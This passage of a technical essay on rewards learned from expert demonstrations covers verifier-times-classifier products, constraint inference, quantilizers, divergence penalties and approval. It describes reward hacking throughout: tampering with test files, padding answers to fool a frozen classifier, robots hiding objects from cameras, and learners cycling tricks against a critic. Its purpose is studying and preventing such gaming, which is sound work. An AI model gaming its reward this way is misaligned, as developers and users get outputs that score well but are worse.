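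Comparing outputs with expert demonstrations can avoid this conflict. If the demonstrations already show the intended behaviour, its distance from them is almost zero, so even a heavily weighted penalty lowers its reward very little. But if no expert has found the best solution, the conflict remains.

### Adding or multiplying

Damani and colleagues also tried adding $D$ to the verifier's result. This made little difference for bug fixing, because fixes that look human tend to be small. On Countdown-Code, the sum performed much worse than the product. The table gives an example with invented scores.

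| Answer | Verifier | D | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed pass | 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| Honest pass | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Honest failure | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

Gaming always passes, while an honest attempt succeeds with some probability $p$. Under addition, an honest attempt earns $1.5p + 0.6(1-p)$ on average, which exceeds the 1.02 from gaming only if $p$ is above 47%. Under multiplication, it earns $0.5p$ on average, which exceeds the 0.02 from gaming if $p$ is above 4%. VARL's model started with an accuracy of about 20%, so on an average puzzle addition would have favoured gaming, while multiplication would have favoured an honest attempt.

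A heavier weight on $D$ would also improve the sum. Damani and colleagues tested only equal weights, so their experiment doesn't show that every sum fails. With a weight of 1.6, honest work is the better strategy if it succeeds more than about 9% of the time. But at that weight, a failed answer with $D$ = 0.9 scores 1.44, while a correct but unusual answer with $D$ = 0.2 scores only 1.32. The product never ranks a failed answer above a correct one, and it doesn't need such a weight.

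The product's protection also depends on the training algorithm. Suppose a group of eight answers has one gamed pass with a reward of 0.02 and seven failures with rewards of zero. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives the gamed answer an advantage of 2.65, the same as if its reward were 1. Damani and colleagues leave out that division, so the advantage is 0.0175. A developer who used the product with standard GRPO would lose much of the protection on hard problems, where a gamed pass may be the only pass in its group.

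Multiplication also has drawbacks. All failures score zero, so the classifier can't help the learner choose between them, and a group in which every attempt fails still gives no signal. A correct answer that the verifier wrongly rejects also scores zero. Gupta and Joshi report that, in one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct and had been rejected mostly because the checker could not handle their language, format or notation. The product also can't distinguish an answer that games the verifier from a brilliant solution that no expert would have written, because both get a very low $D$.

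### Learning prohibitions instead of penalties

A large enough reward can outweigh a graded penalty. Another line of research infers hard constraints, which the learner must never violate. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) assume that the experts' reward is already known and look for the prohibitions that best explain why the experts didn't collect more of it.

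The method starts from the maximum entropy model and gives every trajectory that breaks a constraint a probability of zero. The remaining trajectories share all the probability. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to cutting across a lawn and 0.3 to following the path, but all ten recorded walkers follow the path. Banning the lawn raises the probability of each recording from 0.3 to 1, which makes the ten recordings together about 170,000 times more likely. The best constraint rules out the largest share of the model's original probability without ruling out any demonstration.

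Their algorithm adds one constraint at a time and stops when the next one would improve the fit too little. Without a stopping rule, it would ban everything the experts happened not to do. In a test with 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, the algorithm correctly inferred a barrier in the middle of the room but also banned three clear squares.

Scobee and Sastry's method requires every demonstration to have a probability above zero, so a single demonstration that crosses the lawn makes it impossible to learn the ban. They describe this requirement as a limitation they would like to relax. With a tenth of the Countdown-Code demonstrations changing the test file, the method could never infer that changing it is forbidden. VARL's classifier could still give such changes a lower score, because it compares how often the two sides make them.

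Checking states one by one is practical only in small worlds. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaces the list of prohibitions with a neural network that estimates whether each state and action is allowed, and adds a term that favours few prohibitions. In one test, an agent is meant to drive around a track and earns a reward of 3 each time it drives onto a marked square, but it can game the reward and earn more by stepping back and forth on one square. With constraints learned from experts who drove around the track, the agent drove around it as intended.

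Anwar and colleagues also tested a graded alternative, which adds the logarithm of a GAIL-style classifier's output to the known reward. The two methods did equally well on the original tasks. The researchers then applied what each had learned from a four-legged robot as a constraint on two other robots, one with a different body and goal and one with two disabled legs. The constraints from their own method still worked. Robots trained with the classifier broke no rules but did worse at their tasks than robots trained with no constraints, apparently because the classifier ruled out too much. It had learned to penalize whatever the first robot's experts didn't do, including many things that were merely unnecessary for that robot.

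Constraints, like rewards, are only partially identifiable from demonstrations. Experts may avoid the lawn because it is off limits or because they dislike wet grass. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that many combinations of reward and constraints explain the same demonstrations, so these methods generally assume the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behavior. If the assumed reward leaves out the dislike of wet grass, the method will infer a prohibition that doesn't exist.

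Newer work extends the idea to harder control problems. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) infers constraints for a simulated quadcopter and a real robot arm without examples of violations. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) trains a classifier to separate the states a learner visits from those the expert visits, and uses that classifier as the constraint. This is close to GAIL, except that the classifier limits the learner while a known reward sets its goal.

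For text, a prohibition has to refer to a feature of an answer, such as whether it changes the test file, because almost no two answers are identical. A developer who has thought of that feature can usually write the rule by hand. Constraint inference would be more useful to a developer who can list hundreds of possible rules but doesn't know which ones experts always follow.

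## Does resembling an expert make an output valid?

Mathematics is a good place to test whether expert-like outputs are valid, because people can often check independently whether a proof is correct. A formal proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the starting assumptions, regardless of who wrote the proof or how strange it looks.

### Three hard cases

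A wrong proof can look just like a correct one. In 2009, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and a colleague posed a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. An AI system has now proved it, but an earlier attempted proof, which Aaronson blogged about in 2019, turned out to be wrong, as he recalls in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026). The mistake can be as small as a wrong sign. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics manuscripts on October 6, 2026. The next day it withdrew three and patched 14 because of sign errors, according to *7年心血恐被AI抢先*, from the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026).

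Changing a plus to a minus leaves almost all of a long proof unchanged, so a classifier that has learned what proofs look like has very little evidence of the error. To catch it, the classifier would have to check the mathematics, which demonstrations alone seldom teach it to do. In VARL's bug-fixing experiment, for example, training on the classifier's reward alone barely raised accuracy.

Experts can also share a mistake. The Unitary Synthesis Problem, which Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, is whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently if it could consult the right source of yes-or-no answers. The October release included a proof that it could. Most researchers had expected the opposite, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The Mathocalypse*. If a developer had asked experts for their best guess a month earlier and 80% had answered no, the fitted reward for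 "no" would have been ln 4, or 1.39, higher than for "yes", however many experts the developer had asked.

The same release contains a correct proof that no expert would have written, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains the conjecture roughly as the claim that a certain problem of satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is acceptable. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years. In messages that Aaronson published the next day, Moshkovitz described the new proof's central construction as a "completely new bizarre code" and "some alien craziness", and still suspected that a proof using a more natural code might exist.

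The proof comes with a certificate for the formal checker Lean, so it is valid. But apparently no human had yet understood it, and Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI system. The paper mentioned earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and many of its citations were irrelevant.

| Output | Expert-like | Acceptable | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished proof with one wrong sign | Yes | Until somebody finds the error | No |
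| "No" to the Unitary Synthesis Problem, before October 2026 | Yes | Yes, to most experts | No |
| AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, on October 7 | No | Not to a reader without a proof checker | Yes |

A reward for resembling experts would give the Unique Games proof a low score because the proof is badly written and its construction is unfamiliar. Penalizing the bad writing is fair, since readers need to follow the paper, but penalizing the unfamiliar construction penalizes the discovery itself. The classifier returns a single number, so the developer can't tell how much each reason lowered the score.

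The score also depends on which features the classifier uses. Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the conjecture, and two doctoral students rushed out a weaker result in September, before the AI proof appeared. Huxiu reports that they too had built a new error-correcting code, and that they noted on the first page that the paper wasn't yet in the state they wanted. A classifier that checked only for new codes and hurried writing might therefore have passed the AI proof as expert work, while one that compared the constructions in detail would have rejected it.

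### The argument for the check

Resemblance can still be useful evidence, and the argument for it is simple:

1. Experts' outputs are mostly valid.
2. The learner's outputs are distributed almost as the experts' are.
3. So the learner's outputs are mostly valid.

The argument works best for extreme behaviour. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) use it to argue that an advanced system trained to imitate people would be unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has gained total control over humanity, so a system that did would be easy to tell apart from a human. The argument is weaker for sign errors, because experts make them too and they are hard to spot. Cohen and Hutter also consider systems trained only to imitate, whereas a learner that earns reward from a verifier as well has an incentive to depart from what experts do.

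The first premise is about an average over prompts, so it can hold even if experts fail on the prompts that matter most. Suppose experts are right on 99% of routine prompts, which make up 95% of the total, and wrong on all the hard prompts that make up the rest. They are then right about 94% of the time overall. A perfect imitation would also score about 94% while failing every hard prompt, and those may be the reason for training the learner. Developers can make this premise closer to true by removing bad demonstrations, as Khalifa and colleagues did with the gamed ones, but only when someone has noticed the errors.

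The second premise raises the question of how close is close enough, and the answer depends heavily on how a developer measures distance.

### What a classifier near chance allows

The *total variation distance* (TV) between learner and experts is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outputs. If $P_L(S)$ is the probability that the learner's output falls in the set $S$, and $P_E(S)$ is the same for the experts, then

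$$\mathrm{TV} = \max_S\,\bigl|P_L(S) - P_E(S)\bigr|.$$

The learner's rate of bad outputs is at most the experts' rate plus the total variation (TV) distance between their output distributions. This holds for any definition of "bad", because TV distance limits how much the two probabilities can differ for any set of outputs. Using the bound therefore doesn't require a list of faults.

A classifier can estimate the distance. Suppose it labels every output in $S$ as the learner's and everything else as the experts'. It is then right about a share $P_L(S)$ of the learner's outputs and $1 - P_E(S)$ of the experts'. The average of these shares, called balanced accuracy, is

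$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\bigl(P_L(S) - P_E(S)\bigr).$$

The best classifier chooses $S$ to make the difference as large as possible, so its balanced accuracy is one half plus half of TV.

A classifier accuracy of 55%, only slightly better than guessing, corresponds to a distance of 0.10, which allows ten extra bad outputs in every hundred. If experts produce bad outputs 5% of the time, the learner could produce them 15% of the time. A classifier that attributed every bad output to the learner and every other output to the experts would be right about 15% of the learner's outputs and 95% of the experts', an average of 55%.

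Guaranteeing at most one extra bad output in a thousand requires the best classifier to be no more than 50.05% accurate. Even a test on a million outputs has a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, which is as large as the margin between that limit and chance.

The formula also applies only to the best possible classifier, and a developer has only the one they trained. If that classifier is 80% accurate, the distance is at least 0.6, but if it is 50% accurate, the distance could still be large, because a better classifier might separate the two sides easily. For instance, a program that looks only at length will do no better than chance on proofs with flipped signs, while one that checks each line will find them all. Near-chance accuracy may also result from developers deliberately weakening their classifiers, which they often do to keep training stable.

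The bound describes the worst case, and a learner that maximizes a flawed reward will tend to reach it. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that a learner maximizing reward within a fixed total variation distance of a trusted policy raises the probability only of actions that are optimal under its reward. If the highest-scoring answers are gamed, the learner will shift as much probability to them as the limit allows. With a limit of 0.10, up to ten answers in every hundred would be gamed even if the trusted policy never games any.

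### Limiting how much likelier an output can become

A stricter rule limits the ratio of the probabilities instead of the difference. If no output is more than $c$ times as likely from the learner as from the experts, the same limit applies to the total probability of bad outputs. With $c = 10$, a fault that experts commit once in 10,000 outputs appears at most once in 1,000 of the learner's outputs, and a fault they never commit never appears.

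A *quantilizer* follows this rule by design. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. The system draws candidates from a trusted distribution, such as what experts would do, ranks them by the reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q = 0.1$, it might draw 1,000 patches and pick one of the best 100. No patch is then more than $1/q = 10$ times as likely to be picked as it was to be written by the experts.

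In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) restates Taylor's guarantee. True performance is the written reward $U$ plus a hidden part that nobody wrote down but experts mostly respect. Suppose the hidden part can only subtract and costs the experts at most $k$ on average. The quantilizer's expected true performance is then at least

$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \frac{k}{q},$$

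where the average is over the quantilizer's own choices. If the experts lose 0.01 to hidden faults, picking from the top tenth loses at most 0.1. No other strategy offers a better guarantee under these assumptions.

The guarantee fails if the hidden part can raise an output's value as well as lower it. Suppose half the experts' outputs have a hidden merit worth 100 and the other half have a hidden fault worth −100, so the average is zero. If the written reward ranks the faulty half higher, picking from the top half yields only faulty outputs. The loss has no limit because the merits and faults could be any size. Plain imitation keeps its guarantee because it preserves the experts' mix of good and faulty outputs.

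Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. Systems that only maximized the reward gamed it in all three. One was rewarded for how far right a car was and parked it on the right-hand hill instead of finishing, another leaned a hopping robot forward until it fell over, and the third trapped a pinball between two bumpers. The quantilizers did better than these systems on every task, but only one, which copied the top 1% of the hopping-robot recordings, did much better than plain copying. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying. One likely difficulty is the small amount of data, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about four games.

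MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a system picks each of five successive steps from the top tenth, a particular sequence can become $10^5$ times as likely as it was among the experts.

The limit on ratios applies to brilliant outputs as well as bad ones. If experts would write something like the Unique Games proof once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would write it at most once in a hundred billion. A developer could raise $c$ until such proofs became common, but the limit on all other outputs would then be useless.

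### What a KL budget pays for

Language model developers usually limit the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio. Averaging and taking logarithms both make the limit looser. Suppose experts produce a certain kind of output with probability $p$, and the learner comes to produce only that kind, with the relative odds within it unchanged. Each of these outputs is now $1/p$ times as likely, so the divergence is $\ln(1/p)$, or 9.2 nats (natural-logarithm units) when $p$ is 1 in 10,000.

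Smaller changes cost much less. The smallest divergence that raises the rate from $p$ to $b$ is

$$b\ln\frac{b}{p} + (1-b)\ln\frac{1-b}{1-p}.$$

| Learner's rate of a fault that experts commit once in 10,000 outputs | Smallest KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 3.9 |
| 100% | 9.2 |

A total of 9.2 nats over a 500-token answer averages 0.018 nats per token, which looks negligible. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total instead of the per-token average.

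The KL divergence still has an advantage over total variation. If the reference policy gives an output a probability of exactly zero, a learner that produces it even once in a billion attempts has an infinite KL divergence from the reference. Any finite limit on the divergence therefore rules that output out.

### Close to an imitation but far from the expert

The reference policy is usually a fine-tuned model, not an expert, and a policy close to the model isn't necessarily close to the experts. Suppose the experts never edit the test file, but the model, because it was trained on too few examples, still assigns an edit a probability of one in 1,000. Imitation training minimizes the divergence of the experts from the model, which here is only 0.001 nats, so the model looks nearly perfect. Yet a learner that always edits the file is 6.9 nats from the model and infinitely far from the experts.

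Cohen and colleagues argue that the problem is worst in new situations, where a careful imitator shouldn't be sure what an expert would do. They analyse an idealized imitator that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express and halves a hypothesis's starting weight for each extra bit of program length. Any hypothesis that has predicted the expert well can be modified by adding a clause that switches to maximizing the learner's reward after some event. If the event has never happened, both versions have made identical predictions and fit the data equally well. The modified version has less weight only because the added clause makes its program longer.

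If the clause takes 20 bits, the modified hypotheses together have at least about a millionth of the total weight. A learner can therefore maximize reward after the event using at most 13.9 nats in total, however long it continues, even if the experts would never behave that way. More training data hardly helps, because it only makes the simplest event that hasn't yet happened slightly more complicated to describe.

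Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral. Their learner played a teacher in a conversation and received more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. A fixed budget limited its KL divergence from the original model over the whole conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the learner ended up saying nothing. The student then also said nothing, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Silence added much KL divergence only at the start, because after a few empty turns the original model also predicted more of them.

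With a budget of 10 nats, the learner used almost all of it on the same trick, with moderate success. That budget is enough to make certain something that happens once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence, so they inferred that the learner was further from real conversations than from the model of them. A second language model chose the original teacher over the 10-nat version in about 85% of comparisons.

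This is one experiment with a model that is now old, and the behaviour was unhelpful, not dangerous. The theorem concerns an imitator that nobody can build. The researchers also acknowledge that their experiment didn't test the theory's step that behaviour earning nearly the maximum reward tends to be simple. But the test-file example doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. A classifier trained directly on demonstrations doesn't need an intermediate model of the expert, though it also has to guess in situations that neither the experts nor the learner has encountered.

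The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every still-plausible hypothesis about the expert and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. It uses the leftover probability to ask a human for help. If one of these hypotheses is true, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the expert does, so any limit on the learner's distance from the imitator also limits its distance from the expert. If even one plausible hypothesis gives editing the test file a probability of zero, the learner can't edit it. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large model, and the learner sometimes has to stop and ask for help.

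### Comparing outcomes instead of actions

An example from Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a learner doses insulin for a simulated patient with diabetes, shows why comparing the states two policies visit can work better than comparing only their actions. The flawed reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the learner becomes a little more likely to give slightly less of it. Each dose resembles one that the base policy, the trusted policy the learner started from, might have given. Over time, however, the patient's glucose level goes far outside the healthy range.

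They also recommend replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, which averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm and then subtracts 1. Making a one-in-10,000 event certain gives a KL divergence of 9.2 nats but a $\chi^2$ divergence of 9,999. The table gives their results for the glucose task and for a chatbot, where a larger reward model supplied the "true" reward. Higher numbers are better.

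| Training method | Glucose, true reward in thousands | Chatbot, true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no further training | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| $\chi^2$ penalty on actions | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty on visited states and actions | −48.9 | Same as for actions |
| $\chi^2$ penalty on visited states and actions | −47.6 | Same as for actions |
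| Training on the true reward | −43.4 | Not tested |

In the glucose task, the results depended heavily on what the penalty compared and hardly at all on its formula. The figures are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty weight that gave the best true reward, and a developer wouldn't know which weight that was.

They also prove a guarantee for true reward. Let $r$ be the correlation between the flawed reward and the true one over the states and actions of the base policy. If each gain over the base policy is in standard deviations of its own reward, then

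$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac1r\Bigl(\text{measured gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Bigr).$$

With $r = 0.8$, a measured gain of 3 and a $\chi^2$ of 16, the true gain is at least (3 − 2.4)/0.8 = 0.75. If the learner needs a $\chi^2$ of 36 to achieve the same measured gain, the bound is −0.75, and the policy may be worse than the one it started from. They show that almost none of the penalties based on actions alone can provide such a guarantee. The bound depends on $r$ as well as on the resemblance, so before a developer can use it, somebody has to score a sample of the base policy's behaviour by the true standard.

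### When the best imitation is to fail

All of this assumes that the learner can behave as the experts do. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano describes a robot learning to stack blocks from a human. The human stacks them in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as a human does. By several natural measures, it imitates the human most closely by knocking the blocks over every time.

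The classifier's formula gives the same result. A slow success scores zero, because the human never produces one. If the robot always fails, the best classifier scores each failure 0.05/(0.05 + 1), or 0.048. If the robot stacks slowly 95% of the time and fails 5%, its failures score 0.5 and its successes score zero, for an average of 0.025, about half what it earns by always failing.

Multiplying the score by a verifier's result, as VARL does, removes the reward for failing, but slow successes still get no reward. Hiding the timing from the classifier would solve the problem, but the developer would have to know that speed doesn't matter here, which the demonstrations can't show.

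### Asking experts to judge

An expert watching the robot could easily approve a slow success. In *Approval directed agents*, also on Arbital, Christiano proposes a system that estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Unlike imitation, this lets the system do things the overseer would never have done or thought of.

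Approval also provides the pass mark that demonstrations lack, and it can be tested with far fewer examples. Suppose experts examine 300 randomly chosen outputs and reject none. If the true rejection rate were 1% or more, the chance of this would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 judgements support the claim that experts would reject fewer than 1% of outputs, which a classifier couldn't establish with thousands of comparisons. The claim covers only the version of the learner that the experts examined, and further training can make it out of date.

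Experts can also approve work that they couldn't have produced. According to Christiano, the quality of approved decisions is limited by the system's ability or the overseer's, whichever is lower, but the overseer can take a long time and use assistants, computers and hindsight. An expert who trusts Lean could check that the formal statement matches the conjecture, then approve the Unique Games proof without following the construction. Approval would not have helped with the Unitary Synthesis Problem, because most experts would have approved the wrong answer.

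Judgements can include how serious a mistake would be, which a count of what experts do leaves out. In Christiano's example, a system assigns a 1% chance to a bridge collapsing and assumes the overseer knows for certain whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so the system drives. If the overseer instead rates driving onto a collapsing bridge −200, driving has an expected rating of about −1, so the system stays put.

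Experts sometimes can't judge what they are looking at. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* describes a hypothetical AI system that is inventing new technology and considers a plan in terms its supervisor has never heard of, so the supervisor has no basis for rating it. Christiano also warns that overseers may rate some actions highly because they don't understand them, and that a system that maximizes approval might find and take those actions.

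## How learners game a learned reward

A learner games its reward when it raises its score while the quality the score is meant to measure stays the same or falls. This can happen without intent, because training makes high-scoring outputs more likely regardless of why they scored well. The learner therefore tends to end up producing outputs that its reward overrates.

### When a proxy is safe to optimize

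Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare the true reward with a *proxy*, the reward that training uses. They call the pair *hackable* if some change of policy, from π to π′, raises the expected return $J$ under the proxy and lowers it under the true reward:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

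In one example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it rates cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that leaves out only the kitchen is not hackable, provided the robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms to clean.

The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. Cleaning only the attic, and doing so half the time, earns 0.5 on both. A robot that switches from the first behavior to the second therefore increases its proxy reward but lowers its true reward.

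Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Across all policies that can choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if it rates all policies the same and so gives the learner no guidance. The result still holds when considering only policies that score nearly the maximum, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

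Suppose a learner can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow one of two policies. If the proxy and the true reward are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Any other policy ties with one mixture of these two under the proxy and with one mixture under the true reward. If those mixtures differed, a mixture halfway between them would beat the policy under one reward and lose to it under the other, which would make the pair hackable. The mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies alike.

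A learned reward can rank every answer correctly and still be hackable. The fitted rewards for answers A, B and C were 0, −1.67 and −2.77. Suppose the experts' true rewards are the same for A and B but −5 for C, which leaves out a step. Switching from always writing B to an even mixture of A and C raises the average fitted reward from −1.67 to −1.39 but lowers the average true reward from −1.67 to −2.5.

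A reward inferred from noisy experts would pass the test if the model of the experts were exactly right and the demonstrations unlimited, but no real project meets those conditions. Skalse and colleagues conclude that rewards learned by methods such as IRL are almost certainly hackable, and are perhaps best viewed as "auxiliaries to policy learning". On this view, a developer can use a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, but should validate the policy itself before deploying it.

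They add that their definition is arguably too strict. It calls a proxy hackable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to lead from one to the other. In experiments they cite, Pan and colleagues deliberately built faulty proxies for nine settings, and optimizing them led to gaming in five. Laidlaw and colleagues use a looser definition, in which a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if its best policy earns less true reward than the policy training started from. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that a repaired reward can't be gamed in this looser sense.

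### Exploiting a frozen classifier

The damage from gaming depends on the reward and on how long the learner trains against it. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) gives an unusually clear example because its classifier is simple enough to read.

PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations) reduces each answer to eight numbers. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a separate language model, five are the proportions of different topics, and the last is the answer's length. A logistic classifier uses these numbers, their squares and their products to tell expert answers from the learner's. The learner's reward is log D, where D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that an answer came from an expert. The classifier is a list of weights, so anyone can look up how much each feature counts.

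The expert was GPT-5.1, which answered 2,000 prompts twice, once for an adult and once for a child. The learner was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which the researchers had already fine-tuned on these 4,000 answers. In one run, they fitted a classifier for each audience at the start and then froze it. Despite a KL penalty throughout, the learner's average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the expert's averaged 532.

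The researchers also tracked the classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a random expert answer above a random learner answer. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. By the end of the run, AUC had fallen to 0.076, meaning the classifier scored the learner's answer above the expert's in about 92% of pairs.

In the adult classifier, the weighted terms for length and squared length together add about 2.4 to the log-odds of "expert" when an answer grows from 574 to 1,480 tokens. This multiplies the odds by roughly ten, though terms that combine length with other features change the total.

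The classifier rewarded length even though the expert's answers weren't especially long, probably because fine-tuning had left very little difference between the learner's answers and the expert's for it to learn from. In the matching run with refitting, the first classifier had an AUC of only 0.52, so its weights were based on tiny differences and were unreliable for answers three times as long. Length did not explode when the learner started from the original Instruct model, whose answers the first classifier could distinguish from the expert's much more easily (AUC 0.83).

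The model lost most of its gains from fine-tuning when it learned to game the frozen classifier. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another language model, compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Instruct model. Excluding ties, the fine-tuned model won 79.0% of comparisons before further training on the frozen classifier and 58.1% afterward.

Robots exploit frozen rewards in the same way. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) trained reward models on images with known rewards, then trained simulated robots on the models' predictions. A two-legged robot struck a walking pose and stayed still. An arm meant to lift a toy banana dropped it while the gripper was out of the camera's view and kept collecting reward. Another arm, meant to stack blocks, positioned itself so that it hid them all from the camera.

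Their remedy is a second classifier that estimates whether the reward model is reliable for a given image. If the image is too unlike those the model was trained on, the reward becomes zero. On the lifting and stacking tasks, robots trained this way did about as well as those trained on the true reward. This protects against strange situations but would be less useful against a long answer made of ordinary sentences.

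### Refitting the classifier

After a short warm-up, PARED addresses this by refitting the classifier to each new batch of the learner's answers before scoring it. Each fit gives half the weight to the original data and half to a mix of the learner's answers from the last 30 steps, with the newest counting most, and the expert's answers to the same prompts. If the learner starts to write longer answers than the expert, length becomes a sign of the learner and stops earning reward.

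With refitting, the average length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens, and AUC ended near 0.54. This learner beat the original model in 85.8% of comparisons and the learner trained on the frozen classifier in 84.2%.

The advantage depends heavily on where the learner starts and which features the classifier can use.

| Starting model and features | Wins with frozen classifier | Wins with refitting |
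|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, all eight features | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuned, without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Original Instruct, all eight features | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Original Instruct, without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |

The runs without length were judged separately, so figures can be compared fairly only within a row. Without length as a feature, freezing the reward did almost no harm. A developer who knows which feature the learner will exploit can therefore remove it and skip the refitting. PARED's list of feature weights makes that feature easy to find, but a neural network that reads the whole text has no such list.

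PARED with refitting also improved fine-tuned models in two other settings. Gemma 3-4B's win rate rose from 50.1% to 61.8%, and Qwen's rose from 56.1% to 66.6% on a different set of prompts, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the expert. The demonstrations may not always have caused these gains. Rewarding the helpfulness and harmlessness scores directly, without the classifier, gave fine-tuned Qwen a lower win rate than PARED did (73.8%, against 85.8%) but gave fine-tuned Gemma a higher one (75.9%, against 61.8%). All these figures come from one judge model, and the demonstrations came from language models, not people.

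Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, also use a classifier that changes with the learner. The learner imitates a stronger model using only that model's text, and its reward comes from the classifier, which is trained to tell the two models' text apart. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way performed comparably to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on an automatic evaluation of chat answers.

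Refitting can only respond to gaming that has already happened. In VARL's test with the flawed verifier, for example, gaming declined only after it had become common. A trick that appears in one answer in a thousand gives the classifier almost nothing to learn from. A few hundred padded answers during training do no harm, but a rare fault with serious consequences, such as deleting a user's files, may never become common enough for the classifier to penalize. Refitting also can't penalize a trick that the experts use as often as the learner does.

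### Tricks that return

A classifier that keeps learning can also forget. Suppose experts open 1% of their answers by praising the question, and the learner does so in 20% of its answers because praise raises its reward. The classifier learns to penalize the praise, and the learner drops it. If the classifier then trains on expert answers and just the learner's latest ones, praise appears only in the expert answers. The best classifier gives an answer that opens with praise a score of 0.01/(0.01 + 0), or 1, so the learner is again rewarded for praising the question.

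In RARO, a critic compares the learner's answer with an expert's. Cai and colleagues found that the learner cycled through a fixed set of strategies for fooling the critic, each of which worked again once the critic had forgotten it. They therefore keep every past answer in a replay buffer, and draw half of the critic's training pairs from it and half from the current batch. The learner trains only on fresh answers.

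In the praise example, suppose half of the comparison answers come from the period when the learner used praise 20% of the time. Praise then still appears in 10% of the comparison set, and its score stays at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.10), or about 0.09.

Without the replay buffer, the smallest RARO model's accuracy on DeepMath's mathematics problems fell from 41.3% to 35.4%. This erased its advantage over copying the experts through supervised fine-tuning, which reached 35.7% on the same data. The critic's reward began to swing sharply after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually labelled every pair a tie.

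When the critic calls every pair a tie, learning stops, because all the answers in a group get the same reward and every advantage is zero. Learning can continue when ties are merely frequent. In a healthy run, the critic settled at calling about 70% of pairs ties, and the remaining 30% were enough to learn from. The critic also collapsed into constant ties when Cai and colleagues stopped it from reasoning before it decided.

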